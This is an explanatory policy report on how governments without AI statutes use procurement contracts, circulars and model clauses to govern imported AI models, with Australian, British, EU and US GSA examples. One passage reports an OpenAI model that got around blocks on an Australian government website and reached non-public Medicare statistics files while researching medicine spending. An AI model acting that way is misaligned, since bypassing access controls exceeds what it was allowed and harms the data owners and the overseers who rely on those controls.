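# Public Procurement as AI Regulation in Countries Without an AI Statute

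## Background: public procurement, AI statutes and imported models

Public procurement is the buying of goods and services by public bodies under set rules, usually through competition between suppliers. Ministries buy hospital beds, road repairs and payroll software this way, and in recent years they have begun to buy artificial intelligence (AI) this way too. Most AI products run on a foundation model, a large model trained for general use, on which its developer or other companies build chatbots, search tools and coding assistants. According to *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the British parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, firms headquartered in the United States and China develop the majority of the most advanced models. Most other governments that use such models are therefore importing governments, meaning they buy foundation models developed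 in another country.

Many countries have no AI statute, meaning a law that places duties on those who develop or use AI across the economy. They do have purchasing rules, and a government buying an AI assistant can refuse to pay if the assistant fails the government's tests, require the supplier to report failures within a fixed time, and forbid the use of public records for training. This is regulation by contract, in which a government uses the terms of public contracts to set rules that a statute or regulator would otherwise set.

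### How a government buys

A purchase begins when officials write down the problem they want to solve, estimate the cost and find the money. The wording matters a good deal. If a ministry needs help drafting letters but writes that it needs licences for one named chatbot, it has chosen its supplier before anyone bids.

The next step is the tender, the published invitation to bid, which includes the requirements and scoring rules. For small purchases, most countries let the buyer (the ministry, agency or local authority that signs the contract) skip the full procedure and ask a few firms for quotes. For common goods, a central purchasing agency often runs one large competition and puts the winners on a list from which every ministry can order. The agency's terms for the list apply to all those orders.

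During evaluation, a panel rejects bids that miss a mandatory requirement and scores the rest on price and quality. In most systems, the panel may score bids only on criteria announced in the tender. This rule exists to prevent favouritism, but it also means that once the bids are in, it is very hard to add an AI safety requirement that the tender left out.

At the award stage, the buyer chooses a winner and then signs the contract, usually after a short pause in which losing bidders can object. The buyer has the most bargaining power just before it signs, because until then several suppliers want the sale.

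The next stage is contract management, which for office chairs means little more than counting the delivery and paying the invoice. An AI product needs more attention because the supplier may replace the underlying model several times during the contract, so the product the ministry tested in January may differ from the one its staff use in June. The last stage is exit, when the contract expires or one side ends it. The ministry has to get its data back, make sure the supplier deletes its copies, and move its staff to a replacement. Buyers who don't plan for exit until they reach it tend to find that leaving is too expensive.

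### Contract and statute

A statute binds everyone who fits its description, whereas a contract binds only those who sign it. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, covers companies that put certain AI systems on the EU market whether or not any government buys from them. Ministries, however, may buy from a reseller, a company that sells a developer's model alone or inside its own product. The developer, which trained the model, then owes the ministry nothing under that contract. The usual remedy is a flow-down clause, which requires a supplier to place the same duties on its subcontractors. This works if the developer accepts those duties in its contract with the reseller, but the developer may well decline.

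Statutes and contracts also differ in who enforces them. A regulator with statutory powers can demand documents, investigate and fine on behalf of the public. Only the buyer can enforce a contract, and in practice the job often falls to one contract manager with a dozen other contracts to watch. That official can withhold payment, claim damages or terminate. Withholding payment needs no court and can bring results within weeks, which most regulators can't promise. But the buyer depends on the product, and terminating the contract takes the tool away from its own staff.

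An AI statute and regulation by contract differ most in what they offer the people an AI system affects. If a clinic's chatbot gives a patient wrong advice, an AI statute may let her complain to the regulator or sue. If the chatbot is regulated only by contract, she is not a party to that contract. She can enforce a term only if the legal system allows the parties to give outsiders that right, as English law has since 1999, and the parties have chosen to do so. Otherwise she has to rely on general law, such as privacy, negligence or judicial review of official decisions. Losing bidders can challenge the fairness of the competition, but not the chatbot's later conduct.

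These limits add to wider objections to governing AI through purchasing. The advantage of using contracts is that a government can usually decide what it buys without a new law.

### Which governments belong to the subject

Eight governments come up repeatedly in discussions of AI policy without an AI statute. Their positions differ a good deal, and the latest clear evidence is older for some than for others.

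| Government | Position on an AI statute | Date of position |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | None in force; government plans duties for frontier developers and a regulator | November 2026 |
| United Kingdom | None for frontier AI; ministers reluctant to pass a national AI law | December 2026 |
| Brazil | Bill 2338/2023 through the Senate, waiting in the Chamber of Deputies | August 2026 |
| India | Governance guidelines, no separate AI law | November 2025 |
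| New Zealand | National strategy that relies on existing laws | July 2025 |
| Kenya | National strategy for 2025–2030 | March 2025 |
| Chile | Risk-based bill before Congress | 2025 |
| Canada | Artificial Intelligence and Data Act lapsed when Parliament's session ended | January 2025 |

Australia's government reversed course within a year, dropping its proposed mandatory guardrails for high-risk uses of AI when it published a National AI Plan in December 2025. In *Australia introduces a national AI plan*, Burrett, Gordon and McQuillen (2025) took this as confirmation that there would be no standalone AI Act, but the law firm Mallesons pointed out in *Australia's AI Plan* that the text did not explicitly rule one out. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources explained in *Keep Australians safe* that existing regulators would oversee AI, while a new AI Safety Institute would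 test models and give those regulators independent advice.

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI model researching public spending on medicines got around blocks on an Australian government website and reached non-public files in a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The government said the files held aggregated data and no personal details, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026). White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* reported that OpenAI told the government only months later, a delay the deputy prime minister called "completely unacceptable". On 10 November, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced legislation for frontier AI companies, which develop the most advanced models. They would have to allow independent evaluation, keep security controls in place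 and notify the government quickly of incidents, and a regulator could impose significant penalties, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). The government has given no date for the bill. A parliamentary committee has since made more than 40 recommendations of its own, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* (2026).

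So Australia still counts as a country without an AI statute for now, and it will have reason to keep using contracts after the law passes. The six planned duties concern the safety and security of frontier models. They do not cover where a department's data is stored or whether an assistant answers staff questions correctly. The government's Digital Transformation Agency already publishes a template contract for buying AI systems as cloud services. The Medicare episode also shows a limit of procurement. A contract would have given the government a right to prompt notice only if the government was OpenAI's customer and the clause covered what the developer's models did outside the product being sold.

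British ministers have sent mixed signals about legislating on AI. In an October speech as AI minister, Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary" (Narayan 2026, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*). That month the government tabled a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. In a critical opinion piece, Smith described the clause as giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems (Smith 2026, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*). But in early December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that a UK AI law could cut the country off from the newest models (Constantin 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*).

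That fear of losing access largely explains why an importing government might prefer contracts to a statute. A developer that dislikes a statute may withhold its newest products from the whole market, but if it only dislikes the terms of one tender, it can decline to bid and the rest of the country keeps its access to the model.

For now, Britain relies on its AI Security Institute, which tests models with developers' voluntary cooperation. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee stressed that the institute is not a regulator, and that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access to models before release nor disclosure of incidents. The committee listed ten gaps in the national framework, including access to models, independent verification of safety claims and incident reporting. A buyer can write versions of these three into a contract, but only for what it buys. No buyer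 can fill some of the other gaps, such as the lack of a power to halt a model's deployment altogether.

Brazil came closest to passing a statute. Its Senate passed Bill 2338/2023 unanimously on 10 December 2024. TozziniFreire's *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026) recounted that the Chamber of Deputies agreed a timetable with a vote on 27 May 2026 but missed that date. In July, Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported that the vote would wait until after that year's elections. No news of a vote had appeared by early December. A Brazilian buyer who signs a three-year contract today should expect a statute partway through it.

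India's government released AI governance guidelines in November 2025, under its IndiaAI Mission, to encourage responsible adoption (Hill, 2025). It took the view that existing laws could handle the risks for now. The evidence on New Zealand, Canada, Chile and Kenya dates from the same time or earlier. Given how quickly Australia's government changed its mind, an official in any of these five countries should check for a newer bill before assuming there is no AI legislation.

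Japan is a borderline case. Its parliament passed an AI promotion law in May 2025, and Mallesons grouped it with Europe and South Korea, in contrast to Australia. That grouping is formally right because the law covers the whole economy, but the law only asks companies to cooperate with government policy and sets no fines for those that don't. A Japanese ministry that wants a tested model and a prompt incident report still has to get them some other way, and the contract is an obvious one.

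The United States also has no comprehensive federal AI statute, but it falls outside this report's subject because it exports the models that other countries import. Many of the leading developers are American companies, subject to American courts, state laws and export controls, and they badly want to keep the federal government as a customer. A ministry in Nairobi or Wellington has none of these advantages. It can, however, copy American contract language, above all the clause on large language models that the General Services Administration, the central federal purchasing agency, put into effect on 19 October 2026.

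### Five routes into a ministry

How much a government can demand depends heavily on how the model gets in.

Under a direct contract, the ministry signs with the developer itself. This makes responsibility clearest, because the company that promises to report a fault is also the one that would find it. However, developers tend to reserve such deals for large customers and usually use their own standard terms.

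Many ministries already rent computing power from a cloud platform such as Amazon's, Microsoft's or Google's. These companies also offer a catalogue of foundation models, including some from other developers, and an official with the right permissions can switch one on in an afternoon. The legal basis is the existing cloud agreement, which the ministry may have signed before it considered using chatbots. The cloud company runs the model and handles the data, and for most practical purposes it is the supplier.

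A local reseller is often the most convenient choice for a smaller country. It is registered for tax, is on the approved supplier list, has staff who speak the language and invoices in local currency. It may sell licences to the model or build the model into its own product. But it has little influence over the developer, and may promise things in its bid that it cannot deliver.

The fourth way imported models enter government is as a feature of other software. A ministry bought a word processor or a case-management system years ago, and an update adds an assistant that runs on a foreign model. There is no new tender, so rules that cover only AI purchases do not apply. Officials may not know the assistant exists until a staff member mentions it.

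Finally, a developer may make a free offer or sign a memorandum of understanding, a statement of intended cooperation that usually creates no enforceable duties. Britain signed one with OpenAI in July 2025. A developer can also charge a nominal price, as OpenAI did in August 2025 when it offered its business version of ChatGPT to US federal agencies at $1 per agency for a year. Procurement law in many countries covers only contracts for payment, so a government can accept a free tool without a tender and without the safeguards the tender would have contained. When the free period ends, staff are used to the tool, which weakens the ministry's bargaining position.

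Anyone, including a government, can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee observed that Chinese developers are releasing a growing number of these models and that they are easy to adopt. A ministry that downloads one itself has no supplier to bind by contract. If it pays a local company to host the model, it has a contract with the host but not with the developer, which may not know that the ministry is using it.

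### The health ministry's assistant

As a hypothetical example, a health ministry in an importing country without an AI statute wants a chat assistant for 5,000 staff. It buys through a local reseller at $30 per user per month, the price Microsoft set when it launched the Copilot assistant for its office software in 2023. The annual bill is 5,000 × $30 × 12 = $1.8 million.

Staff will use the assistant to draft letters, summarise clinical guidelines and translate leaflets. The ministry does not intend it for diagnosis, but nothing prevents a nurse from pasting in a patient's notes and asking for one.

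The reseller is a local firm with a help desk and a good record of supplying laptops. The developer is abroad and has never dealt with the ministry. The ministry has a contract with the reseller, which has a separate contract with the developer that the ministry has not seen. Yet the developer controls most of what the ministry worries about: where the text goes after a nurse presses enter, how long anyone keeps it, and when a new model replaces the old one. The reseller may learn of a new model from a public announcement.

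## Making AI purchasing rules binding on government agencies

The health ministry, the tax office, the police and the local authorities each sign their own contracts. If the government wants all of them to demand tests, incident reports and data terms from AI suppliers, it has to require its officials to do so. Without an AI statute, it has to do this through the administrative instruments that already govern all government purchases.

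### Instruments for binding buyers

These instruments differ in who can issue them, how quickly they can be issued, whom they bind and how a later government can undo them. The times below are rough because they depend on each country's procurement law.

| Instrument | Who issues it | Time needed | Whom it binds | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular | Finance ministry or cabinet office | Days to weeks | Ministries that spend from the central budget | Another circular |
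| Executive order | President or governor | Days, plus months for detailed rules | Agencies under the executive | A successor's signature |
| Mandatory policy | Treasury board, or digital agency with cabinet backing | Months | Agencies within its scope | A new version |
| Standard clauses | Purchasing or digital agency | Months | Suppliers that sign them; buyers only if another rule requires the clauses | Withdrawal or a new version |
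| Standard bidding documents | Purchasing agency, sometimes with an auditor's approval | Months to a year | Buyers that use them, or all buyers where the law requires it | A new approved version |
| Framework agreement | Central purchasing agency | Often a year or more | Listed suppliers, and buyers that order from the list | Expiry, usually after a few years |

In most parliamentary systems the quickest of these is a finance ministry circular, because the ministry already controls the money. On 23 July 2020, India's Department of Expenditure amended the government's financial rules and ordered bidders from countries sharing a land border with India to register with a government committee before competing for public contracts. The order covered ministries, state-owned companies and public sector banks, and did not need a vote in parliament. A circular on AI purchasing could work the same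 way, but it might not bind courts, legislatures and local authorities, which often follow their own purchasing rules.

The nearest equivalent in a presidential system is an executive order. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed Executive Order N-5-26 on 30 March 2026, giving state agencies 120 days to produce certification requirements for companies that want to sell AI to the state. In Bloomberg Government's *California AI Order's Procurement Play Is a Regulation Shake-up* (2026), the legal adviser Cat Casey listed three areas for the certifications: illegal content such as child sexual abuse material, harmful bias, and violations of civil rights. She called the order faster than legislation, which is right, and harder to unwind than policy, which is doubtful. A later governor can rescind the order with a signature, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027. An executive order also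 binds only the executive branch. California's courts, for instance, have their own contract terms on generative AI.

A mandatory policy takes longer to write, but it can stay in force when a bill fails. Canada's Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees government spending and administration, issued its Directive on Automated Decision-Making in 2019. A federal department that uses software to make or support decisions about people must score the system's likely impact on a published questionnaire, and the score determines how much outside review, explanation and human involvement the system needs. A department that buys a proprietary system must also secure the right to access and test it. The directive stayed in force after the proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act lapsed. Its scope is narrow. It covers software that recommends whether to grant a benefit but mostly excludes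 assistants that draft letters.

An instrument's title does not reliably show whether agencies must follow it. In May 2025, Japan's Digital Agency published a guideline on buying and using generative AI, which a council of senior officials from across the ministries had adopted. Despite its title, the guideline required each ministry to appoint a chief AI officer, screen its projects for high risk and use checklists for its tenders and contracts. British procurement policy notes, which the Cabinet Office issues to central government, can be binding or optional. One note from 2020 required departments to give social value at least 10% of the marks in their tenders. The note on AI, numbered 02/24, offers only optional questions about suppliers' use of AI, according to the Crown Commercial Service's *AI Buyers Guidance*. The guidance also describes an intermediate status, under which central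 departments must follow the government's playbook on digital projects or explain why they have not.

Chile's purchasing agency, ChileCompra, put its requirements into standard bidding terms for data science and AI projects. The Comptroller General, who checks the legality of many government acts before they take effect, approved the terms in advance. An agency that uses them fills in the annexes for its own project and avoids a separate legal review, which saves time.

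Framework agreements and similar lists of approved suppliers have the advantage of binding both buyers and suppliers. The standard order form in the British government's purchasing system for AI excludes all supplier terms outside the agreed documents, as in an order that began in January 2026 (Contracts Finder, *DPS Schedule 6 (Order Form Template and Order Schedules)*). Buyers on G-Cloud, the government's catalogue of cloud services, must also start from the official order form (Contracts Finder, *G-Cloud 14 Call-Off Contract*). But ministries can often buy elsewhere, and the agency may be unable to change the main terms until it reruns the competition, by which time the technology has changed.

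### Australia's mandatory policy and optional contract terms

Australia has a binding policy on AI in government, but its AI contract terms are optional. Version 2.0 of the policy took effect on 15 December 2025 and binds non-corporate Commonwealth entities, roughly the departments and agencies that are legally part of the Commonwealth. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Implementation* (2025) encourages corporate entities, such as the national broadcaster, to apply the policy too. Defence and the intelligence agencies are exempt, though they may adopt parts of it.

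The policy governs how agencies use AI, with some requirements set use by use. Contract terms are a separate matter. The Digital Transformation Agency published model clauses in March 2025 and a full contract template in October. *DTA exploring AI use in tender evaluations* (Pollock, 2025) describes the template as a starting point for managing AI-specific risks. Neither the clauses nor the template is compulsory. The law firm article *New model clauses for AI and what they mean for procurement* (Dawson, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the clauses still show suppliers what the government expects, and that private customers will copy parts of them.

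The Digital Transformation Agency's *AI Contract Template (Cloud version)* is a complete contract of more than 170 pages, with six sections covering core terms, security, compliance with laws, support, AI, and wider procurement policies. The AI section has one version for off-the-shelf products that the buyer will refine itself and another for bespoke systems or products that the supplier adapts. The buyer deletes the version it doesn't need. Both versions assume that the AI runs in the cloud, so a ministry that hosts an open-weight model on its own computers needs different terms.

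The drafters left some clauses unmarked, labelled others optional, and left blanks in many for the buyer to fill. For an off-the-shelf product, the unmarked clauses include the buyer's approval of the underlying model, notice of incidents, a way to stop the system immediately, human oversight, logs and the return of data. A structured testing period, user instructions and a risk management system are optional. The optional clauses in the core terms include those on acceptance testing (tests a product must pass before the buyer accepts and pays for it), resellers and auditing the supplier's AI records. Because the agency offers the whole document "as guidance only", a buyer may also drop the unmarked clauses.

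If a hurried drafter at the health ministry used this template to buy the assistant through its reseller, keeping every default and deleting every option, the contract would look respectable but contain no acceptance tests or reseller terms. The cross-references also need checking. In version 1, the off-the-shelf clause that lets the buyer terminate over an unapproved model refers to clause numbers from the other version, which the buyer will have deleted.

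There is a good argument for leaving clauses optional. The Australian Government Solicitor, the government's legal service, stressed in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) model clauses* (2025) that buyers have to select clauses to suit how they will use AI and the risks it brings. A 170-page contract would be excessive for a handful of transcription licences. But buyers seem to want more direction than they have. Pollock (2026) reported in *DMP2's Software and Cloud module updated to combat ambiguity, unclear guidance* that, after a consultation on the software section of the government's main digital supplier panel, the panel's users were asking for clearer guidance on AI provisions, among other things.

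A government can meet both concerns by making a few clauses compulsory and leaving the rest to the buyer. Australia has moved that way with consultants. After Deloitte partly refunded the government for a report that contained AI-generated errors, ministers announced that suppliers on two government-wide panels, for management advice and for staffing, would have to disclose any planned use of AI when they quote for work. The Oberon Review reported that the existing AI clauses were optional. The panels let the government make disclosure a condition of doing business without passing a law or persuading each department.

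### What the published clause sets cover and leave blank

A government that wants a compulsory core of clauses can adapt existing ones. Besides the Australian template, two sets are widely known. A community of public buyers supported by the European Commission published model clauses in 2023 and revised them in 2025, with a full version for high-risk AI and a light version for other AI. The GovAI Coalition, which American local governments formed in November 2023, wrote a vendor agreement. According to the coalition's *A Guide to Our Deliverables* (2024), its members drafted the agreement and six other documents in four months.

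| | Australian template | EU high-risk clauses | GovAI vendor agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Complete contract | Schedule to another contract | Addendum with ten provisions |
| Written for | National agencies buying cloud AI | Public bodies buying AI that the AI Act treats as high-risk | US state and local governments |
| Covers | Model approval, incident notice, stop function, banned products | Risk management, contents of documentation, rights over data, audit | Performance, bias, human oversight, incident response, audit |
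| Left to fill in | Specification, length of testing, some deadlines | Accuracy levels, transparency and oversight measures | Technical facts, which the supplier enters on a form |
| Left out | Systems on the buyer's own computers | Payment, acceptance, delivery times, applicable law | Privacy and cybersecurity |
| Status | Guidance | Working document, not an official position | Template |

The EU model clauses have drawn the sharpest criticism. Albert Sanchez-Graells, a scholar of procurement law, reviewed both editions on his blog. In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, he called Article 8, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, "an empty shell" because its substance lies in two annexes, one blank and the other nearly blank. A ministry without expertise would have to rely on technical standards that others write or let bidders propose the content, and in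 both cases it would be taking its rules from the industry. A ministry with enough expertise to fill in the annexes would hardly need the clauses. His larger worry is that officials will sign the clauses and believe they have dealt with the risks.

The text largely supports his criticism. In the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025), the annex on accuracy contains only an instruction to the buyer to describe the required levels. The annexes on transparency and human oversight are no more detailed. The missing accuracy levels affect other articles, because the supplier must test the system against thresholds set in advance. The clauses also let the supplier judge whether the remaining risks are acceptable. But other parts have more substance than the phrase "empty shell" suggests. The annexes on technical documentation and user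 instructions list in detail what the supplier must hand over, and the articles on risk management and audit can be applied as written.

A central agency cannot set an accuracy level for a system it knows nothing about, so some blanks are unavoidable. Sanchez-Graells proposes a library of worked-out options for each annex. This should be manageable, since many ministries are likely to buy the same few things: a chat assistant, translation, transcription and a coding tool. One competent team could complete the annexes for those four, and other ministries could copy them.

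Governments that import European contract clauses have more reason than European ones to fill in the annexes. In the EU, the AI Act sets accuracy requirements for high-risk systems, so the contract is not the only source of the duty. If a Kenyan ministry copies the accuracy article but leaves its annex empty, its supplier has promised only "an appropriate level" of accuracy.

The American vendor agreement instead requires the supplier to fill in a form, the AI FactSheet, about the system's purpose, training data and performance, and to keep it up to date. This creates little work for the buyer, but someone still has to judge the answers. A privacy specialist in one US city told researchers that her department asked suppliers for performance figures but could not tell whether they were good. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026), a study of the FactSheet, notes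 in its introduction that there is little evidence on how officials use such forms.

The coalition can't compel anyone to use its agreement, but its package includes a template AI policy that a city's staff can take to their council for a vote. The policy requires vendors to complete the FactSheet and accept the agreement, and once the council approves the policy, the clauses are compulsory in that city. A national government can similarly make clauses compulsory by issuing a circular that names and attaches them.

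How many clauses to require is a matter of judgement. The Open Contracting Partnership, a non-profit that works on public procurement, recommends short contracts in its guidance *Contract clauses*. It warns that unrealistic demands for transparency or accuracy can prolong negotiations or cause them to fail. For off-the-shelf products, it suggests that buyers compare the vendor's standard licence with their own requirements and focus on the differences.

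### How AI gets in without a tender

Compulsory clauses only help if there is a contract to put them in, and agencies often acquire AI without negotiating one. The best evidence on this comes from American cities. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, by Johnson, Silva and colleagues, draws on interviews of 60 to 90 minutes with 19 employees of seven cities, most of whom worked in IT or innovation departments. Between December 2023 and June 2024, they described how an AI purchase would run in their city and what difficulties they saw. The researchers found interviewees through personal contacts and referrals, so the sample leans towards large cities, and they did not speak to suppliers or residents.

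The researchers found that many AI products skipped steps of the standard purchase, sometimes including the competition between suppliers or the contract negotiation. A later article, *Want Accountable AI in Government?* (Johnson, Silva and Heidari, 2025), states that most resources for responsible AI procurement do not apply to the majority of AI acquisitions. Nineteen interviews can show that these side routes exist and how they work, but not what share of purchases takes them. National ministries also have larger legal departments than most cities, but small-purchase thresholds, gifts and software updates are not unique to American cities.

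**Small purchases.** Officials can often use a government payment card for purchases too small to require a tender. One procurement director told the researchers that tender thresholds sort projects by risk, as measured by dollar value. Dollar value is a poor measure of risk for AI licences, which are cheap but can expose sensitive records. At $30 per user per month, a health ministry unit of 20 people would pay $7,200 a year, which may well fall below the threshold. If 250 units did the same, the ministry would spend the full $1.8 million without a tender, and each unit would have accepted the supplier's standard terms by ticking a box. Rules against splitting a purchase may not help if the units never consulted each other.

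The remedy is to separate the review of AI from the tender. Staff can go on buying small licences without a competition, provided that a named reviewer has approved the product first. Three of the seven cities had set up AI reviews outside the formal procurement process. One built its review into its online purchasing system, which made an official there fairly confident of catching any AI that came through. The finance ministry can help enforce the review by refusing to reimburse card payments for software without an approval number. The review also has to be quick. Staff often bypassed tenders because they found them cumbersome, and they would avoid a slow review too. A short catalogue of approved products, with the government's terms already agreed, would spare most of them the wait.

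In 2018 the public learned that police in New Orleans had been using predictive software from the data company Palantir. Because Palantir had donated the software, the deal did not trigger the usual checks, and council members did not know it existed. In another city in the study, even a gift needs a scope of work and a contract.

That second city's practice is the one to copy. A circular can define a purchase as any arrangement under which a public body obtains an AI product, whether or not it pays, and can value a free product at its list price. A free year of the health ministry's assistant would then count as a $1.8 million purchase. National procurement law may define a contract more narrowly, but a circular can instruct officials without changing the law. For a trial, the circular can require a fixed end date, no automatic conversion to a paid plan, and no real patient records until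 the reviewer has approved the product. The circular should cover university partnerships separately, because the ministry may have an agreement with the university but none with the company whose model the researchers use. The ministry should sign only if the university will pass on the ministry's data terms to the company.

An employee can open a free account with an AI vendor without a partnership or purchasing card. An IT leader in the study recalled a colleague who used a free transcription tool that risked passing on residents' information and confidential business, which the vendor could then use to improve its models. Procurement clauses don't apply here, because the only agreement is between the vendor and the employee who accepted its terms. The ministry needs a staff rule against putting official information into unapproved accounts, and the rule is much easier to follow if staff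 have an approved tool. Australia's government plans its own secure chatbot for public servants.

Six of the interviewees described struggling to switch off AI features that suppliers had added to software their cities already depended on. One city stopped paying for Zoom because it was uncomfortable with the AI notetaker. It could hold its meetings on another video-call service, but a payroll system is harder to replace.

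The California Courts' *GenAI Contract Provisions* require a contractor to notify the court of generative AI it had not previously reported, and to stop providing it if the court so directs. If the court accepts the feature, the two sides amend the contract to describe it. A ministry can put such a clause into all new software contracts, including those that don't involve AI at signing, and add it to old ones at renewal. The ministry should also require new AI features to be off until it turns them on, because otherwise staff may have used a feature for weeks before the notice arrives.

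American officials call it piggybacking when one public body joins a contract that another has already negotiated. The City of Santa Ana's *Knowledge Assistant Licensing Agreement* (2026) with the company Madison AI has an appendix that allows other entities to use it. Piggybacking saves time, but the joining body takes on terms written for someone else's needs, and often nobody renegotiates them. A circular can allow piggybacking on condition that the supplier signs the government's compulsory clauses as an addendum. Central purchasing agencies should also check their own older framework agreements, as a ministry may be ordering AI under terms that predate it.

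Each of these remedies works only if somebody notices the purchase. A rule that covers any use of AI, however the product was acquired, is more robust. The Canadian province of Prince Edward Island takes this approach in its *Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A department that identifies a business need AI might meet must submit the use case under the government's AI standard, whatever the price. The same rule can cover systems already in use, which the city reviews mostly missed because the reviews were so new. A ministry could have three months to register every AI tool it uses, with no penalty for those it declares, and then work through the list, starting with the riskiest.

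Reviewers also need the power to refuse. In one city where AI review was required, an IT director turned down a product because the vendor called basic performance information "proprietary". In other cities the reviewers could only advise, and many purchases went ahead even though the vendor had not met the city's standards. A finance ministry can issue a circular that gives reviewers a veto and lets only a minister or permanent secretary override it, by giving written reasons.

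## Bargaining with foreign developers and their resellers

A reviewer's veto can keep a product out of a ministry, but the ministry has to persuade its supplier to get better terms. The health ministry's reseller will probably agree to most requests, because a contract worth $1.8 million a year may be its largest. The developer has much less reason to agree, since losing one ministry would barely affect it.

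### What decides whether a developer agrees

The ministry is weakest on contract size. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, wrote in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026) that the company's annualised revenue had passed $20 billion in 2025. The ministry's $1.8 million is 0.009% of that. Even this overstates the ministry's share of OpenAI's revenue, because OpenAI has almost certainly grown since then and the reseller keeps part of the price.

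If ten similar ministries bought together, their $18 million a year would still be less than a tenth of one per cent of OpenAI's 2025 sales figure, or about eight hours of sales. But pooling would spread the cost of negotiating over a larger order. If a special agreement takes $200,000 worth of the supplier's legal and engineering time, that is 11% of one ministry's annual bill but about 1% of the pooled bill, which a sales manager can justify to head office. The ministries can also share one negotiating team, and resellers will compete harder for the order. The developer still won't retrain its model or change its release schedule for them, since it builds one product for the whole world. If all ten ministries adopt the same product, they will also all find it hard to leave.

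Governments can offer developers more than money. OpenAI sold ChatGPT to US agencies for $1 each, presumably because it wanted the government's name on its customer list and wanted staff to get used to the product. A small country can also use its name to bargain, especially if its health service would be the first in the region to adopt the product. But it has to agree its terms before the minister appears on stage with the company's chief executive, because after that the developer already has the publicity.

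Competition helps a ministry most when several products can do the job, such as drafting letters or translating leaflets. A supplier that knows its rivals will accept a mandatory term has a reason to accept it too. This advantage fades once the IT department has connected the tool to other systems, so the ministry should use the tender to settle anything it may need in the third year, including renewal prices. It should also test its second choice properly. A ministry that can switch to a product it has already tested can refuse a bad offer, and the supplier will usually know whether the ministry can switch.

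Developers also consider what each term would cost them. Many already promise not to train on business customers' data, so making the same promise to a ministry adds almost no cost. Other terms require a special setting for one customer, and the most expensive would change the model or the release process for everyone. Before publishing a tender, the ministry can sort its demands into these groups and decide which of the expensive ones it would give up.

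### What the largest buyer got: the GSA clause

The US federal government is probably the most attractive public customer an AI developer can have. It spends more than $100 billion a year on IT, according to the Government Accountability Office. It negotiated the GSA clause largely in public, with two drafts and two rounds of comments before the final text. Smaller buyers can treat the final clause as a rough ceiling on what they can get by asking.

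GSA published the first of these drafts on 6 March 2026, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*. Under GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), contractors could use only American AI, with no foreign components. The government could use the system for "any lawful Government purpose", and the system could not refuse a request because of the supplier's policies. The Defense Department had recently had a dispute with the developer Anthropic over this point.

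The draft also made the contractor, the company that signs with GSA, responsible for every company that "directly or indirectly" provided, ran or licensed the AI. In an example from Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause*, a 200-person firm selling a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs would have been certifying that its AI provider complied with every provision. The health ministry's reseller would be in much the same position.

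GSA had planned to add the clause that spring to its Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of pre-approved suppliers. It postponed the change when suppliers asked for more time to comment, according to GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh*. In April the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026), a trade association of government suppliers, warned that burdensome terms could drive companies out of the government market.

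A second draft followed on 17 June. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) compares it with the first. GSA issued the final text at the end of September. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) and the law firm Wiley's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* describe what changed.

| Issue | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
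|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | All AI capabilities | Large language models, except in common products such as word processors or where incidental | Language-model products the government buys, including document and productivity tools; contractors' internal use exempt |
| Foreign AI | Banned, components included | Preference for US-controlled systems; incidental foreign components allowed | Control rules remain, but need not flow down to fully open models or open-source components |
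| Duties down the chain | Contractor answers for every AI provider | Separate flow-down clauses for four roles | Flow-down only to subcontractors that handle government data |
| Vetting of suppliers | No separate duty | Due diligence | "Best efforts" at due diligence |
| Objectivity of answers | "Commercial efforts" to meet "Unbiased AI Principles" | More specific ban on embedding partisan judgements | "Reasonable efforts" at accuracy and objectivity |
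| Cost of removing the system after termination for cause | Contractor pays reasonable costs | Capped, percentage left blank | Capped at 25% of the affected order |
| Conflict with suppliers' own terms | Clause prevails | Clause prevails | Clause prevails, including over click-through terms |

The June draft drew more than 75 comments. Palantir, Nvidia and Microsoft were all concerned about its effect on open and third-party models (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). Palantir, whose platform runs other companies' models, asked GSA to withdraw the clause, arguing that GSA had no authority to make a government-wide rule and that it was irrational to hold a platform responsible for models it did not control.

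Nvidia, which makes AI chips and also publishes open models, argued that a company releasing an open model may never see government data or have any relationship with the government. It said such a company could not comply with the flow-down duties, so contractors would have to stop using its model. Microsoft, Palantir and OpenAI were among the more than 230 companies that signed a July letter defending open-weight models, partly because such models help customers avoid dependence on one provider. PSC (2026), a trade association of federal contractors, also called the flow-down duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models.

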